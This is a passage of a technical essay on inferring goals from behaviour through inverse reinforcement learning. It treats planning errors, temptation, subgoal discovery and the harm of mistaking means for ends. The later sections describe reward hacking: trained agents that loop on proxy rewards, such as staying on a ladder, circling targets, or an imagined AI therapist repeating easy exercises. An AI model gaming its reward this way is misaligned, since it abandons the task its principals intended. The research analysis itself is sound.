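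The suboptimal runs came from the same model of limited planning that the program assumes, which gave it an advantage. A fairer test used thirty runs from each of five people. After seeing three-quarters of a run, the program ranked the correct gem as the most likely goal 79 per cent of the time. On runs by noisily rational agents, the figure was only 58 per cent.

The limited-planning model also matches people's judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed ten runs to eight people and asked which gem the agent wanted. Across the runs, the correlation with people's average answers was 0.89 for the limited-planning model and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. Alanqary and colleagues repeated the comparison with sixteen runs and eighteen people, who earned more for giving the true goal a higher probability. Their model added occasional slips in carrying out a plan, and its correlation with people's answers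 was 0.87. When the agent locked itself out of the red gem, people still recognised that it wanted that gem, while the noisily rational model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one within reach. For runs that contained only slips, however, models without planning mistakes fitted people's answers slightly better.

None of these experiments tests whether the agent wanted the key for its own sake. The observer knows from the start that the agent wants exactly one gem, so a key can only be a means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all goals as final and consider only a fixed list of them. To apply the method to the original question, the observer has to add goals such as "a gem, and keys as well" to that list.

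In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues use a richer list, in which each goal is a small program that awards points. They collected 394 goals that people invented for a game of launching a ball. One player awarded 5 points for getting the ball over some conveyor belts without touching a portal, and 10 for landing it in a bin. The first part is a step towards the second but also earns points of its own, like the key under hypothesis K. We can't tell how common such mixed goals are elsewhere, because the instructions asked players to assign points to separate achievements, but an observer can infer one only if the list includes it.

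The hypotheses should also include mistaken beliefs. Under hypothesis M, the agent wants only chests but wrongly expects the useless key to open one, so it thinks the key is worth 3. M predicts the detour exactly as well as K does. With priors of 0.70 for C, 0.20 for K and 0.10 for M, a detour changes the probabilities to 0.28, 0.48 and 0.24. K is still the most probable hypothesis, but it is no longer more likely than not.

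### Impatient and tempted agents

Delay introduces a mistake that is particularly easy to confuse with a liking for keys. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents that discount hyperbolically. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where k measures impatience. Unlike an agent with a fixed gamma, such an agent can change its mind as a reward gets closer, without learning anything new.

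Imagine a maze with a chest worth 1 and a snack worth 0.3 that ends the run. The agent can reach the snack directly in four steps. It can also fetch a key and continue to the chest, but that route passes the snack. With k at 1, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Where the agent is | Snack | Chest | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 steps away, 0.060 | 12 steps away, 0.077 | Chest, so it heads for the key |
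| At the key | 3 steps away, 0.075 | 9 steps away, 0.100 | Chest |
| Next to the snack | 1 step away, 0.150 | 7 steps away, 0.125 | Snack |

The agent fetches the key, eats the snack and never opens the chest. An observer who assumes a constant gamma of 0.95 and no noise will conclude that the agent likes keys, because otherwise it would have gone straight to the snack. A key worth 0.03 would explain the longer route. The observer will also conclude that the chest is worth at most 0.41, since the agent passed it up. Both conclusions are wrong, because the agent wanted the key only for the chest and valued the chest at 1.

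Evans and colleagues call this agent naive because it doesn't foresee that it will give in. A *sophisticated* agent does foresee this and may take a longer route to avoid the temptation. It would take a fourteen-step path to the chest if that path kept away from the snack. An observer who knew nothing about temptation might then look for something attractive along the longer path.

With the right model, giving in to temptation can help show how much an agent values the goal it gave up. In the example, the chest must be worth between 0.78 and 1.2, because the agent would have gone straight to the snack if it were worth less and resisted the snack if it were worth more. Evans and colleagues find the same pattern in a simulated town, where a naive agent sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, so it must prefer the café, but only slightly.

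Their program infers preferences, beliefs and impatience together. In one test, the agent ate doughnuts on two occasions out of three, yet the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The 0.59 is only weak support for the café, and it depends on the prior, rising when the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely.

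Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar routes. They rated temptation the best explanation both when the agent gave in to it and when the agent took a longer route to avoid it. They had already seen two occasions on which the agent seemed to prefer the café, so the experiment is better evidence that people recognise temptation than that they can infer preferences from a single tempted choice.

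*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) offers a rival account of temptation, dividing the agent into a quick system 1 that prefers a doughnut and a deliberate system 2 that prefers a kale smoothie. System 2 chooses, but incurs a penalty for overruling system 1. In the paper's example, system 2 values the smoothie at 1 and the doughnut at −1, while system 1 values them at 0 and 1. The agent therefore chooses the smoothie only if the penalty is at most 2 per unit of value that system 1 loses. When the agent chooses for tomorrow, this limit rises to 3.3, because system 1 discounts future rewards more steeply than system 2 (the paper uses discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99). An agent with a penalty of 3 will eat a doughnut today but order a smoothie for tomorrow.

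The paper then simulates such agents on a grid, with fifty runs from every starting tile, and gives the inference program the true discount factors. IRL that assumes a single rational agent infers that the agent likes doughnuts, because the agent eats them whenever it starts nearby. The correct two-system model infers that only system 1 likes them. A two-system model with the wrong assumption about whether system 1 anticipates system 2's choices succeeds in one case and fails in the other, so more realistic psychology may not help if the details are wrong.

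Even with the correct model, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent "really" wants doughnuts. The paper assumes that the agent's true interests are those of system 2, but someone could reasonably say that pleasure in a doughnut is also a terminal goal, and that the agent has two conflicting goals.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, even with better data, IRL generally can't infer enough about the reward of an agent with non-exponential discounting to identify the correct optimal policy. This is worse than the ambiguity described earlier for noisily rational agents with a constant gamma, where the possible rewards differed only by shaping and so all led to the same best policy in the observed maze. Skalse and Abate's result is compatible with those of Evans and colleagues,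 who report probabilities that depend on a prior over a limited set of agents and do not claim that behaviour alone identifies the reward.

### Whether simplicity can choose the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who doesn't know how an agent plans can't identify its reward by inferring the planner and reward together and choosing the simplest combination.

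They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward into a policy, however foolish the rule. A planner and a reward fit the agent if together they produce its policy. Any reward at all then fits, because some planner ignores its reward and produces the observed policy regardless. Four of the pairs that fit an agent fetching a key and opening a chest are especially awkward:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the agent |
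|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for others | It likes every step for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for others | It hates every step and always does what it hates most |
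| Plans well, but for the opposite of its reward | −1 for opening the chest | It wants the chest to stay shut and always fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs *degenerate*. The first is the habit explanation of the key, and the second treats a habit as a taste, much as the log-policy reward did. Experiments may be unable to rule them out, because all four pairs can reproduce the agent's complete policy, which specifies what it would do in every situation, including every altered maze.

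In the argument about simplicity, a pair's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits the agent, a few extra lines of code can run its planner on its reward to obtain the policy, and a few more can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The fourth pair is just as easy to produce, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back. Counting the program's running time doesn't solve the problem either.

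Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that, for people, a reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify exactly how strong each human bias is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. This part of their argument is informal, and it is less convincing for a simple agent in a maze. If the agent plans a short route to the chest, a program that does the same may be the shortest description of its policy, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer.

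Even then, the observer would be relying on a small difference. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of code halves a pair's probability, so five extra bits would give odds of 32 to 1. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. More observations can't help, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour, so the odds between them never change.

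A wrong choice could lead to a much worse outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a result by Everitt and colleagues about a machine that has no information about which reward is right. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the greatest possible shortfall.

### Learning about the planner from elsewhere

People still judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*. An observer who makes some of the same assumptions can rule out the stranger pairs. For example, assuming only that the agent tends to seek what it values rules out the possibility that it wants the chest shut and always fails.

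Another source of outside knowledge is the agent's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls when her opponent, Bob, bets with great confidence. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, but seeing whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's behaviour would tell us what she wanted.

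An observer could similarly look for a step in the maze agent's program that searches for chests and fetches a key only when one is needed. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean. For example, a variable named "chest" might track something else.

Often the observer cannot read the agent's program and knows only a range of plausible planners. In the detour example, suppose the observer thinks the agent's rationality is equally likely to be 0.2, 1 or 3. A single detour then raises the probability of K from 0.20 to only 0.52. But if the observer has first watched the agent fetch a useful key twenty times out of twenty, a rationality of 0.2 becomes unlikely, because such a careless agent would probably have missed a few. The same detour now raises the probability of K to 0.77. The twenty trips gave almost no evidence about whether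 the agent likes keys, but they showed how carefully it acts, which made the later detour more informative. This inference depends on assuming from the start that the agent is noisily rational, which the twenty trips could not have justified by themselves.

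## The case for treating intermediate steps as goals in their own right

An engineer who wants a robot to open chests may not need to know whether the demonstrator valued the key for its own sake or only for opening the chest. The robot struggles mainly because it gets no early sign that it is getting closer to opening one. If it picks among four directions at random, it will follow a particular fifteen-step route to the chest about once in a billion attempts, but a particular five-step route to the key about once in a thousand. Rewarding it for reaching the key therefore lets it start learning long before it first opens a chest. On this practical view, the observer should divide demonstrations into intermediate steps, or subgoals, and treat each one as a goal.

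*HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a surgical robot that stitches wounds. The ultimate measure of success is the size of the scar, but nobody can measure that until long after the robot has made its choices, so checking that each stitch is even is more useful for teaching the robot.

### Hierarchical IRL

HIRL stands for hierarchical IRL. The method assumes that the engineer already knows the true reward, which is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and has demonstrations from an expert who is good at earning it. The method therefore doesn't try to find out what the expert wants. It looks for another reward, with earlier payments, that will teach a learner to do about as well on the original task. It has five steps:

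1. The algorithm describes each moment of each demonstration by a list of features, such as the agent's position and speed.
2. It looks for transitions, which are moments when the pattern of movement changes. Within one stretch of movement, the next features are roughly a fixed matrix A times the present ones, plus noise, and a transition is a moment when A changes. The algorithm doesn't need to calculate A. It sorts short windows of the recording into clusters of similar movement and marks a transition wherever one window falls into a different cluster from the window before.
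3. It pools the transitions from all the demonstrations and clusters them by where and when they happened. Each cluster gives a region that the demonstrators passed through at about the same stage. These regions, in order of time, are the subgoals.
4. It adds a record of progress to the state, with one entry for each subgoal. An entry changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reaches that subgoal, but only if the entry before it is already 1.
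5. It runs maximum entropy IRL with the entries of the record as extra features.

Suppose that in every demonstration the agent walks east to a key and then south to a chest. The agent changes direction at the key, so the algorithm marks a transition there. If the key lay on a straight line between the start and the chest, and the features recorded only position, the algorithm would find no change at the key and would miss it.

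### Why the order needs a record

Rewarding each subgoal separately, without a record of which ones are complete, can lead a learner to attempt them in the wrong order. Suppose a robot can sense which tile it is on but not whether it has a key. The key is two tiles to its left, the chest is five tiles to its right, and the run ends at the chest's tile. An engineer sets a reward of 0.1 for the first visit to the key's tile and 1 for reaching the chest's tile, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. Going straight to the chest is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Fetching the key first is worth 0.1 × 0.95² + 0.95⁹, or about 0.72. The robot therefore earns more by going straight to the chest and arriving without the key.

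Raising the key's reward to 0.3 makes the correct order worth 0.90, but the robot still can't follow it reliably. It has to step left from the starting tile on its way to the key and right from the same tile on its way back, and a policy based only on position treats both visits the same. Including the record in the state lets the policy choose a different action once the robot has been to the key. The engineer can also make the chest's reward depend on the record, so that the robot earns nothing by going to the chest first.

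The agent in the original maze avoids this problem because its state already includes whether it has a key. Krishnan and colleagues built a grid with two goals on either side of a narrow passage, where the second goal gave a reward only if the learner had already reached the first. The state did not include whether it had done so. The learner struggled in the passage because the right direction depended on this missing information. When the researchers added a record of progress based on five demonstrations, it learned to reach the goals in the correct order.

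On the two motion-planning grids, the highest average rewards were 0.99 and 0.86 with ordinary maximum entropy IRL, and 1.84 and 1.83 with HIRL. A simpler method, which rewarded the learner for getting closer to the next subgoal without using IRL, scored 1.83 and 1.76. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the subgoals and the record of which ones had been reached, rather than from inferring a reward.

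Getting the key and then the chest is a goal about a sequence of events, so no single state expresses it. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) define all goals as preferences between whole histories of observations and actions. They used this definition to infer the goals of rats choosing between two wells that differed in the amount of sugar water or the delay before it arrived. The goals fitted to the rats' choices put more weight on large amounts and short delays than goals fitted to random choices did. Most IRL methods would attribute a preference for short delays to the discount factor, but here it is part of the goal. Defining goals over histories can capture order, but it also gives the observer more ways to explain the same choices.

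### How much the subgoals help

The main test of HIRL was a simulation of parallel parking with random steering errors. The learner earned a reward of 1 for stopping the car between two obstacles and nothing otherwise. From five demonstrations, HIRL found two subgoals, which corresponded to positioning the car and turning it to the right angle before reversing. Using these subgoals, the learner reached an 80 per cent success rate in 32 per cent fewer time-steps than with maximum entropy IRL.

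Krishnan and colleagues also ran a harder version in which the learner could not sense the car's speed. The first three rows of the table give success rates after 1,250 episodes of practice in the easier version and 2,000 in the harder one:

| Method | Speed visible | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| HIRL | 93% | 86% |
| Baseline without subgoals | 60% | Under 10% |
| Copying the demonstrations directly | 17% | Under 10% |
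| HIRL, best at any point in training | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, best at any point in training | 95.0% | 44.4% |

When the learner could sense the car's speed, maximum entropy IRL eventually did almost as well, so the subgoals mainly made learning faster. They helped much more when the learner couldn't sense speed. A car can be in the same place at the same angle whether it is pulling forward or reversing, and the learner can use the record to tell which stage it has reached. Much of the gain may therefore come from better memory. No comparison gave the learner the record without the extra rewards, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

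Krishnan and colleagues report that learning converged up to six times faster with HIRL, but the gain varied widely between tasks. On a simulated two-link pendulum, HIRL reached 60 per cent success 2.5 times faster. In a maze with only one route to the goal, it converged 60 per cent more slowly than ordinary IRL, because the demonstrations already showed the route and the subgoals only added states. HIRL also learned more slowly than ordinary IRL in a pinball game, where every bounce changed the ball's movement and the algorithm found too many subgoals.

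A follow-up by Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), *SWIRL*, divides tasks in a similar way but learns a separate reward for each stretch between transitions. It reached 60 per cent success in about a third of the time-steps that maximum entropy IRL needed and used about a fifth as many demonstrations as learning the policy directly. The researchers also used a surgical robot to test how well SWIRL could cut along curved paths after demonstrations of straight cuts.

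*Inverse Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that few other researchers have worked on delay in IRL, and cites Krishnan and colleagues for their work on delayed rewards. The paper itself addresses delays in what the learner observes, such as signal lag in remote surgery.

### Asking people for the subgoals

People often know which steps a task requires, so the observer can ask them. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a person gives one or two full demonstrations and names the subgoals that every successful route must pass through, such as the exit between two rooms. The learner then tries to reach each subgoal in turn. If it takes too many steps to reach one, the person demonstrates only that part.

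Pan and colleagues tested this on grids of 12 by 12, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 tiles and on a parking task with about 5,000 states. Their learner generally needed fewer demonstrated steps than learners that used ordinary maximum entropy IRL or received a whole new demonstration after each failure. On the largest grid, it was slightly worse at first than the learner that received whole new demonstrations. Randomly chosen subgoals worked on the smallest grid but failed on the 16 by 16 one, so the choice of subgoals matters. People chose the subgoals in these tests, but a shortest-path program produced the demonstrations, so the saving in demonstrated steps may not correspond to the same saving in human effort.

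A state can appear often in demonstrations just because the agent must pass through it to reach a reward, although Pan and colleagues argue that states which appear more often will typically have higher rewards. If nobody can open the chest without fetching the key, a reward for the chest alone already predicts a visit to the key in every successful run, so maximum entropy IRL need not give the key its own reward.

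The extra demonstrations could also distort the inferred reward. If the learner keeps failing to find the key, the person will demonstrate that part again, and the key will appear more often in the data. An observer might then infer a higher reward for the key, even though the demonstrator doesn't value it any more than before.

### Goals that change over time

In HIRL, a demonstrator has one overall task and completes it in stages. Another approach lets the goal itself change. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assume that an animal has several reward functions, which they call intentions, and acts on one at a time. At each step, the animal keeps its current intention or switches to another, with fixed probabilities.

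The observer chooses the number of intentions, and the algorithm starts with a guess at each intention's rewards and the probabilities of switching between intentions. It uses these guesses to calculate how likely each recorded step is to have come from each intention. It then re-estimates each intention's rewards, giving more weight to the steps that probably came from that intention, and updates the switching probabilities. It repeats both stages until the estimates stop changing much.

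Zhu and colleagues applied this to two groups of ten mice, which had spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes and a water port at one of them. For mice whose water had been restricted beforehand, the algorithm found one intention that led directly to the port, which the researchers called "thirsty", and another that led back to the entrance, which they called "tired". The thirsty intention was more probable at first, and the tired one gradually replaced it. For mice without the restriction, the two intentions were "exploring" and "tired". The names are reasonable interpretations of where the mice went, but the data don't show whether a mouse returned to the entrance because it was tired or because it had drunk enough.

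The method predicted the mice's behaviour better than an earlier one in which rewards change gradually, so Zhu and colleagues suggest that animals' intentions may change in sudden steps. But in their simulated test, their method did better even when both methods allowed only one intention, so switching can't explain all of its advantage there.

In a further experiment, mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had learned which one it was, the researchers moved the water to the other spout. Both two and three intentions fitted reasonably well, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically:

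| Intention | How the mouse chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stayed after getting water, switched after getting none | 86% |
| Disengaged | Tended to stay after getting water, chose at random after getting none | 64% |
| Exploration | Switched whether or not it had got water | 56% |

The mice may have wanted water throughout. Exploration was most common soon after the water moved, when trying the other spout could help a mouse find it again. The model treats every change of strategy as a change of reward, so it can't show whether exploring was a goal in itself or a means of finding water.

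The same model could describe an agent that first seeks keys and then chests, with one intention that rewards keys and another that rewards chests. If the key is usually five steps away, a switching probability of 0.2 per step gives roughly the right timing. But this probability doesn't depend on whether the agent has found a key. If the observer moves the key to fifteen steps away, the model gives only a 4 per cent chance that the agent will still be seeking keys after fifteen steps. An agent that wants the key in order to open the chest would keep looking until it had one. So if the agent always switches just after picking up a key, however long that takes, a single reward for the chest explains its behaviour better.

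The model can still be useful for finding past switches in a recording, even when its assumption about them is wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, the agent was more likely to give up on its destination after hitting a barrier, so its switches depended on where it was. The algorithm still recovered how the probability of having given up changed over a run.

### Usual steps and wanted ones

The two ways of choosing subgoals differ in what they can reveal about the agent's goals. Pan and colleagues look for states that every successful route has to pass through. The location of the only key in the maze is such a state, and an agent that wants only the chest has to go there just as often as one that also likes keys. The steps that best fit this definition therefore reveal the least about whether the agent wants them for their own sake.

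HIRL looks for places where demonstrators consistently change how they move, so it can also pick out steps that the task doesn't require:

| What the agent does in every demonstration | Does HIRL find a subgoal? | Is it necessary for opening the chest? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns after fetching the only key | Yes | Yes | Nothing about whether it likes keys |
| Turns a corner in the only corridor | Yes | Yes | Nothing about whether it likes corners |
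| Picks up the only key on a straight path | Not from position alone | Yes | Nothing about whether it likes keys |
| Makes a detour for a spare key | Yes | No | It likes keys, acts from habit or wants a spare |

Consistency across demonstrations shows that the agent usually takes a step. It is evidence that the agent wants the step for its own sake only if the agent knew it could have reached the chest more easily without it. An observer who knows the maze can check whether an easier route exists. The demonstrations alone may not show this, because if the agent takes the step in every run, they never show what happens when it doesn't.

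### When the distinction matters

For some purposes, it is enough that subgoals make learning faster or describe the behaviour well, and there is no need to know which steps the agent wanted for their own sake. This is true for an engineer who only wants to copy behaviour under the same conditions, a neuroscientist who wants to divide a long recording into stages and compare an animal's brain activity in each, and a teacher deciding which part of a task to demonstrate again.

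The distinction matters when the step is no longer necessary. Suppose the robot starts a new run already holding a key. If its chest reward depends on a recorded visit to the key's usual tile, it has a reason to go there first, even though a demonstrator who wanted only the chest would go straight to the chest. An assistant that mistakes a person's subgoals for terminal goals might bring them more keys when they would rather have help with the chest. A learner trained on the wrong reward may also pursue keys at the expense of chests.

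An engineer who knows the true reward, as HIRL assumes, can reduce this risk by using potential-based shaping to reward the robot for picking up a key. The robot gets an early signal, but its best policy is still the one that is best for opening chests. A badly chosen subgoal might still slow its learning. HIRL's own rewards for progress might change which policy is best, because maximum entropy IRL can give the entries of the record any weights that fit the demonstrations.

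## How much harm follows from mistaking a means for an end

Suppose a demonstrator wanted only the chest, but an engineer infers a reward function that also rewards getting the key, then trains a machine on it. Some researchers expect this mistake to do little harm or even to help, while others have shown that in some environments a very small error leads to the worst possible behaviour. The mistake is in the reward itself, unlike when an agent learns to value keys although its reward is correct.

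### Why the mistake might help

On the mild view, rewarding a machine for reaching the key gives it a useful hint. A person values the key because it leads to the chest, so the machine will do the task in much the same order as a person would. It will also learn faster, because the reward comes early.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, report results that support this view. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them the true score. Instead, people compared pairs of one- or two-second clips, and a program learned a reward from their preferences. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent rarely discovers by chance how to overtake other cars. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences did better than the same kind of agent trained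 on the true score. For Ant, a simulated robot, people's answers worked better than those of a simulated judge, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

So rewarding an agent for the means can help. But each of these results comes from a single training run with human feedback, and neither shows what happens when an agent can keep collecting that reward without finishing the task.

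### A three-state counterexample

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue against the mild view with a very small environment:

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability epsilon, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental | −1 | Goes to the terminal state | Remains |
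| Terminal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

For example, the agent might search for a key in the common state, carry a heavy key in the instrumental state, and open a chest in the terminal state, after which the search starts again. The agent acts indefinitely, and the person judges it by its average reward per step.

Let M be 100 and epsilon 0.01. With the transition probabilities in the extended version of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so it earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. This is the best possible average. An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0. An agent that goes to the instrumental state and stays there earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

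Suppose the engineer's proxy reward is correct except at the instrumental state, where it is M/20, or 5, instead of −1. Under this proxy, always moving earns 105 every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there, and its true reward will average −1 per step. It would do the same if the proxy reward at that state were anything above 0.99, which is less than 1 per cent of the reward at the terminal state.

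### The degree of conflation

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

c × proxy = (1 − beta) × true reward + beta × value − k

The constants c, which can be any positive number, and k, which can be any number, change only the proxy's units and starting point. Beta is the *degree of conflation*. It is above 0 and at most 1, and at 1 the proxy is the value function. Because the agent acts forever without discounting, "value" means the total future reward that the best policy earns from a state, counting each step's reward relative to the best average.

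In the example, if we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental state has a value of 97.06. An agent there has skipped an average wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.97. The terminal state has a value of 99.03. The instrumental state therefore has the lowest reward of the three, but nearly the highest value. Mixing in even a little value changes the best policy under the proxy:

| Beta | Proxy reward at the instrumental state | Proxy average if the agent always moves | Proxy average if it stays there | True average of the agent that results |
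|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 8.81 | 1.07 | 8.81 | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

The harm jumps from zero at a beta of 0.02 to its maximum at 0.03, rather than growing gradually with the error. The proxy that gives a reward of M/20 has a beta of about 0.06.

Theorem 1 generalises this result within the three-state environment. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and epsilon small enough. The value of the instrumental state is close to M, so conflation adds roughly beta × M to the proxy for each step spent there. Always moving adds only about epsilon × M per step, because the agent spends most of its time waiting. Staying therefore scores higher on the proxy once beta is above roughly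 epsilon + 1/M, which is 0.02 in the example. The 1/M term comes from the true reward of −1 for each step in the instrumental state.

The proof uses stricter conditions than necessary. It requires epsilon to be below a third of the minimum degree, and M to be above 9 divided by the square of that degree. With M at 100, the proof covers only degrees above 0.3, although the calculation shows that 0.03 is enough.

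### Which environments are sensitive

According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties make an environment sensitive to this mistake. States with high reward are hard to revisit, and there are states with high value but well below average reward that the agent can visit often. The importance of the first property is clear if we keep M at 100 and shorten the wait:

| Epsilon | Average wait in the common state | Proxy reward above which the agent stays at the instrumental state | Beta above which it stays |
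|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 9.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 33 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 step | 50 | None |

A large error does no harm if the agent can return to the terminal state quickly. If returning adds no delay, even a proxy equal to the value function leads to the right behaviour. The view that mistaking a means for an end does little harm is therefore correct for some environments.

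Mistaking a means for an end does little harm if the agent can collect the reward for the means only once. In a maze with a single key that opens a chest, an agent that gets a proxy reward of 0.2 for picking up the key then has nothing left to gain except the chest. If the agent instead gets a reward for every time step on which it holds the key, it may never open the chest. An engineer who isn't sure whether an action is a means or an end can reduce the risk by rewarding it only once.

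Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it using a learned reward. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, and the agent then stays on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward, whereas the agent could keep collecting reward on the ladder. This fits the theory well, but a learned reward can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody measured how much of this learned reward was actually value. In *Private Eye*, another game from the same study, the agent moves back and forth beneath a suspect's window. Sometimes it jumps and misses, which suggests that the learned reward is also high when the agent nearly catches him. Marklund and colleagues regard that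 as a separate problem.

Rewards that engineers write by hand can have the same fault. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving. In 2016, Amodei and Clark described a racing boat that got points for hitting targets along the course and learned to go in circles hitting the same ones.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer periods. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success, and cured patients leave, it gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-intentioned provider would notice and correct this, but add that the therapist might then pursue another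 intermediate goal that also needed correcting.

### How preference learning produces the error

An engineer need not choose to reward means, because a common way of learning rewards from people's preferences can do so by itself. The model that Christiano and colleagues used says

probability of preferring clip A to clip B = exp(reward in A) / (exp(reward in A) + exp(reward in B))

where "reward in A" is the sum of the rewards during the clip. Nothing that might happen after the clip affects the prediction. But a person who sees an agent pick up a key in the last frame may prefer that clip because they expect the agent to open a chest next. To explain that choice, the model has to assign the reward to the key.

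Theorem 2 in Marklund and colleagues' paper gives conditions under which the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The person scores a clip by summing its rewards and adding the value of its final state, while the program has unlimited data but assumes the usual model of how people score clips. Each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain.

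In the proof, both clips begin in the same state, so the reward there cancels and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The program models the same choice as depending on the difference in reward between those states. With enough data it matches the person's choice probabilities exactly, so its difference in reward must equal the person's difference in value. Because the comparisons are linked, this equality extends to every pair of states.

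By Theorem 3, in the three-state environment an agent that maximises such a reward has a true average of −1 for any epsilon below 1, provided that M is greater than

(1 + epsilon + epsilon²) / (1 − epsilon²)

With epsilon at 0.01, M only needs to be slightly above 1.01. The proxy is now the value function, which is nearly as high at the instrumental state as at the terminal one, and the agent can collect that value at every step by staying at the instrumental state.

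The problem appears only when an agent adds up the learned reward over many steps, so checking that reward against more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal it. A person who compares staying at the instrumental state with moving on from it prefers moving on by about seven to one, and the learned reward predicts exactly these odds. It also correctly ranks the terminal state above the instrumental one.

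Longer clips would help. Suppose one clip shows the agent staying at the instrumental state for 102 steps, and another shows it moving on, waiting and returning to the same state. The person scores the first clip at about −5 and the second at about 196. The reward learned from single steps favours the first clip, so a program trained on many such pairs would have to revise it. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value. The three-state example suggests that this mixture could still be harmful.

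It is less certain how often people choose this way. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, cite Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments as evidence that they do. Christiano and colleagues did suggest that their learned reward favoured behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. However, they were explaining results from 1,400 answers given by a simulated judge, which compared only the true reward within each clip. The judge did not consider later reward, so any credit the learned reward gave to such behaviour must have come from the learning program. People's preference for nearly overtaking cars in Enduro is better evidence that they look ahead.

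### Adding what the person expects next

Marklund and Van Roy propose changing the model of choice so that it includes the person's expectations. Each clip gets a score called the *bootstrapped return*:

score = sum of rewards during the clip + V(state where the clip ends)

V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The probability of choosing a clip depends on the difference between the two scores, as in the usual model. The program fits the reward and V together but gives the agent only the reward.

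It can separate the two because clips that end in the same state have the same V. Suppose two clips end with the agent on the same tile, holding the maze's only key. The agent picks up the key during the first clip but has it from the start of the second. Someone who wants only the chest should have no preference. Someone who enjoys seeing keys picked up should choose the first clip, and someone who enjoys seeing them held should choose the second.

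It is essential that the clips in this test start in different states. If both clips in every pair started in the same state, the program could add a shaping term to the reward and subtract its potential from V without changing any predicted choice, and the old ambiguity about the key would return.

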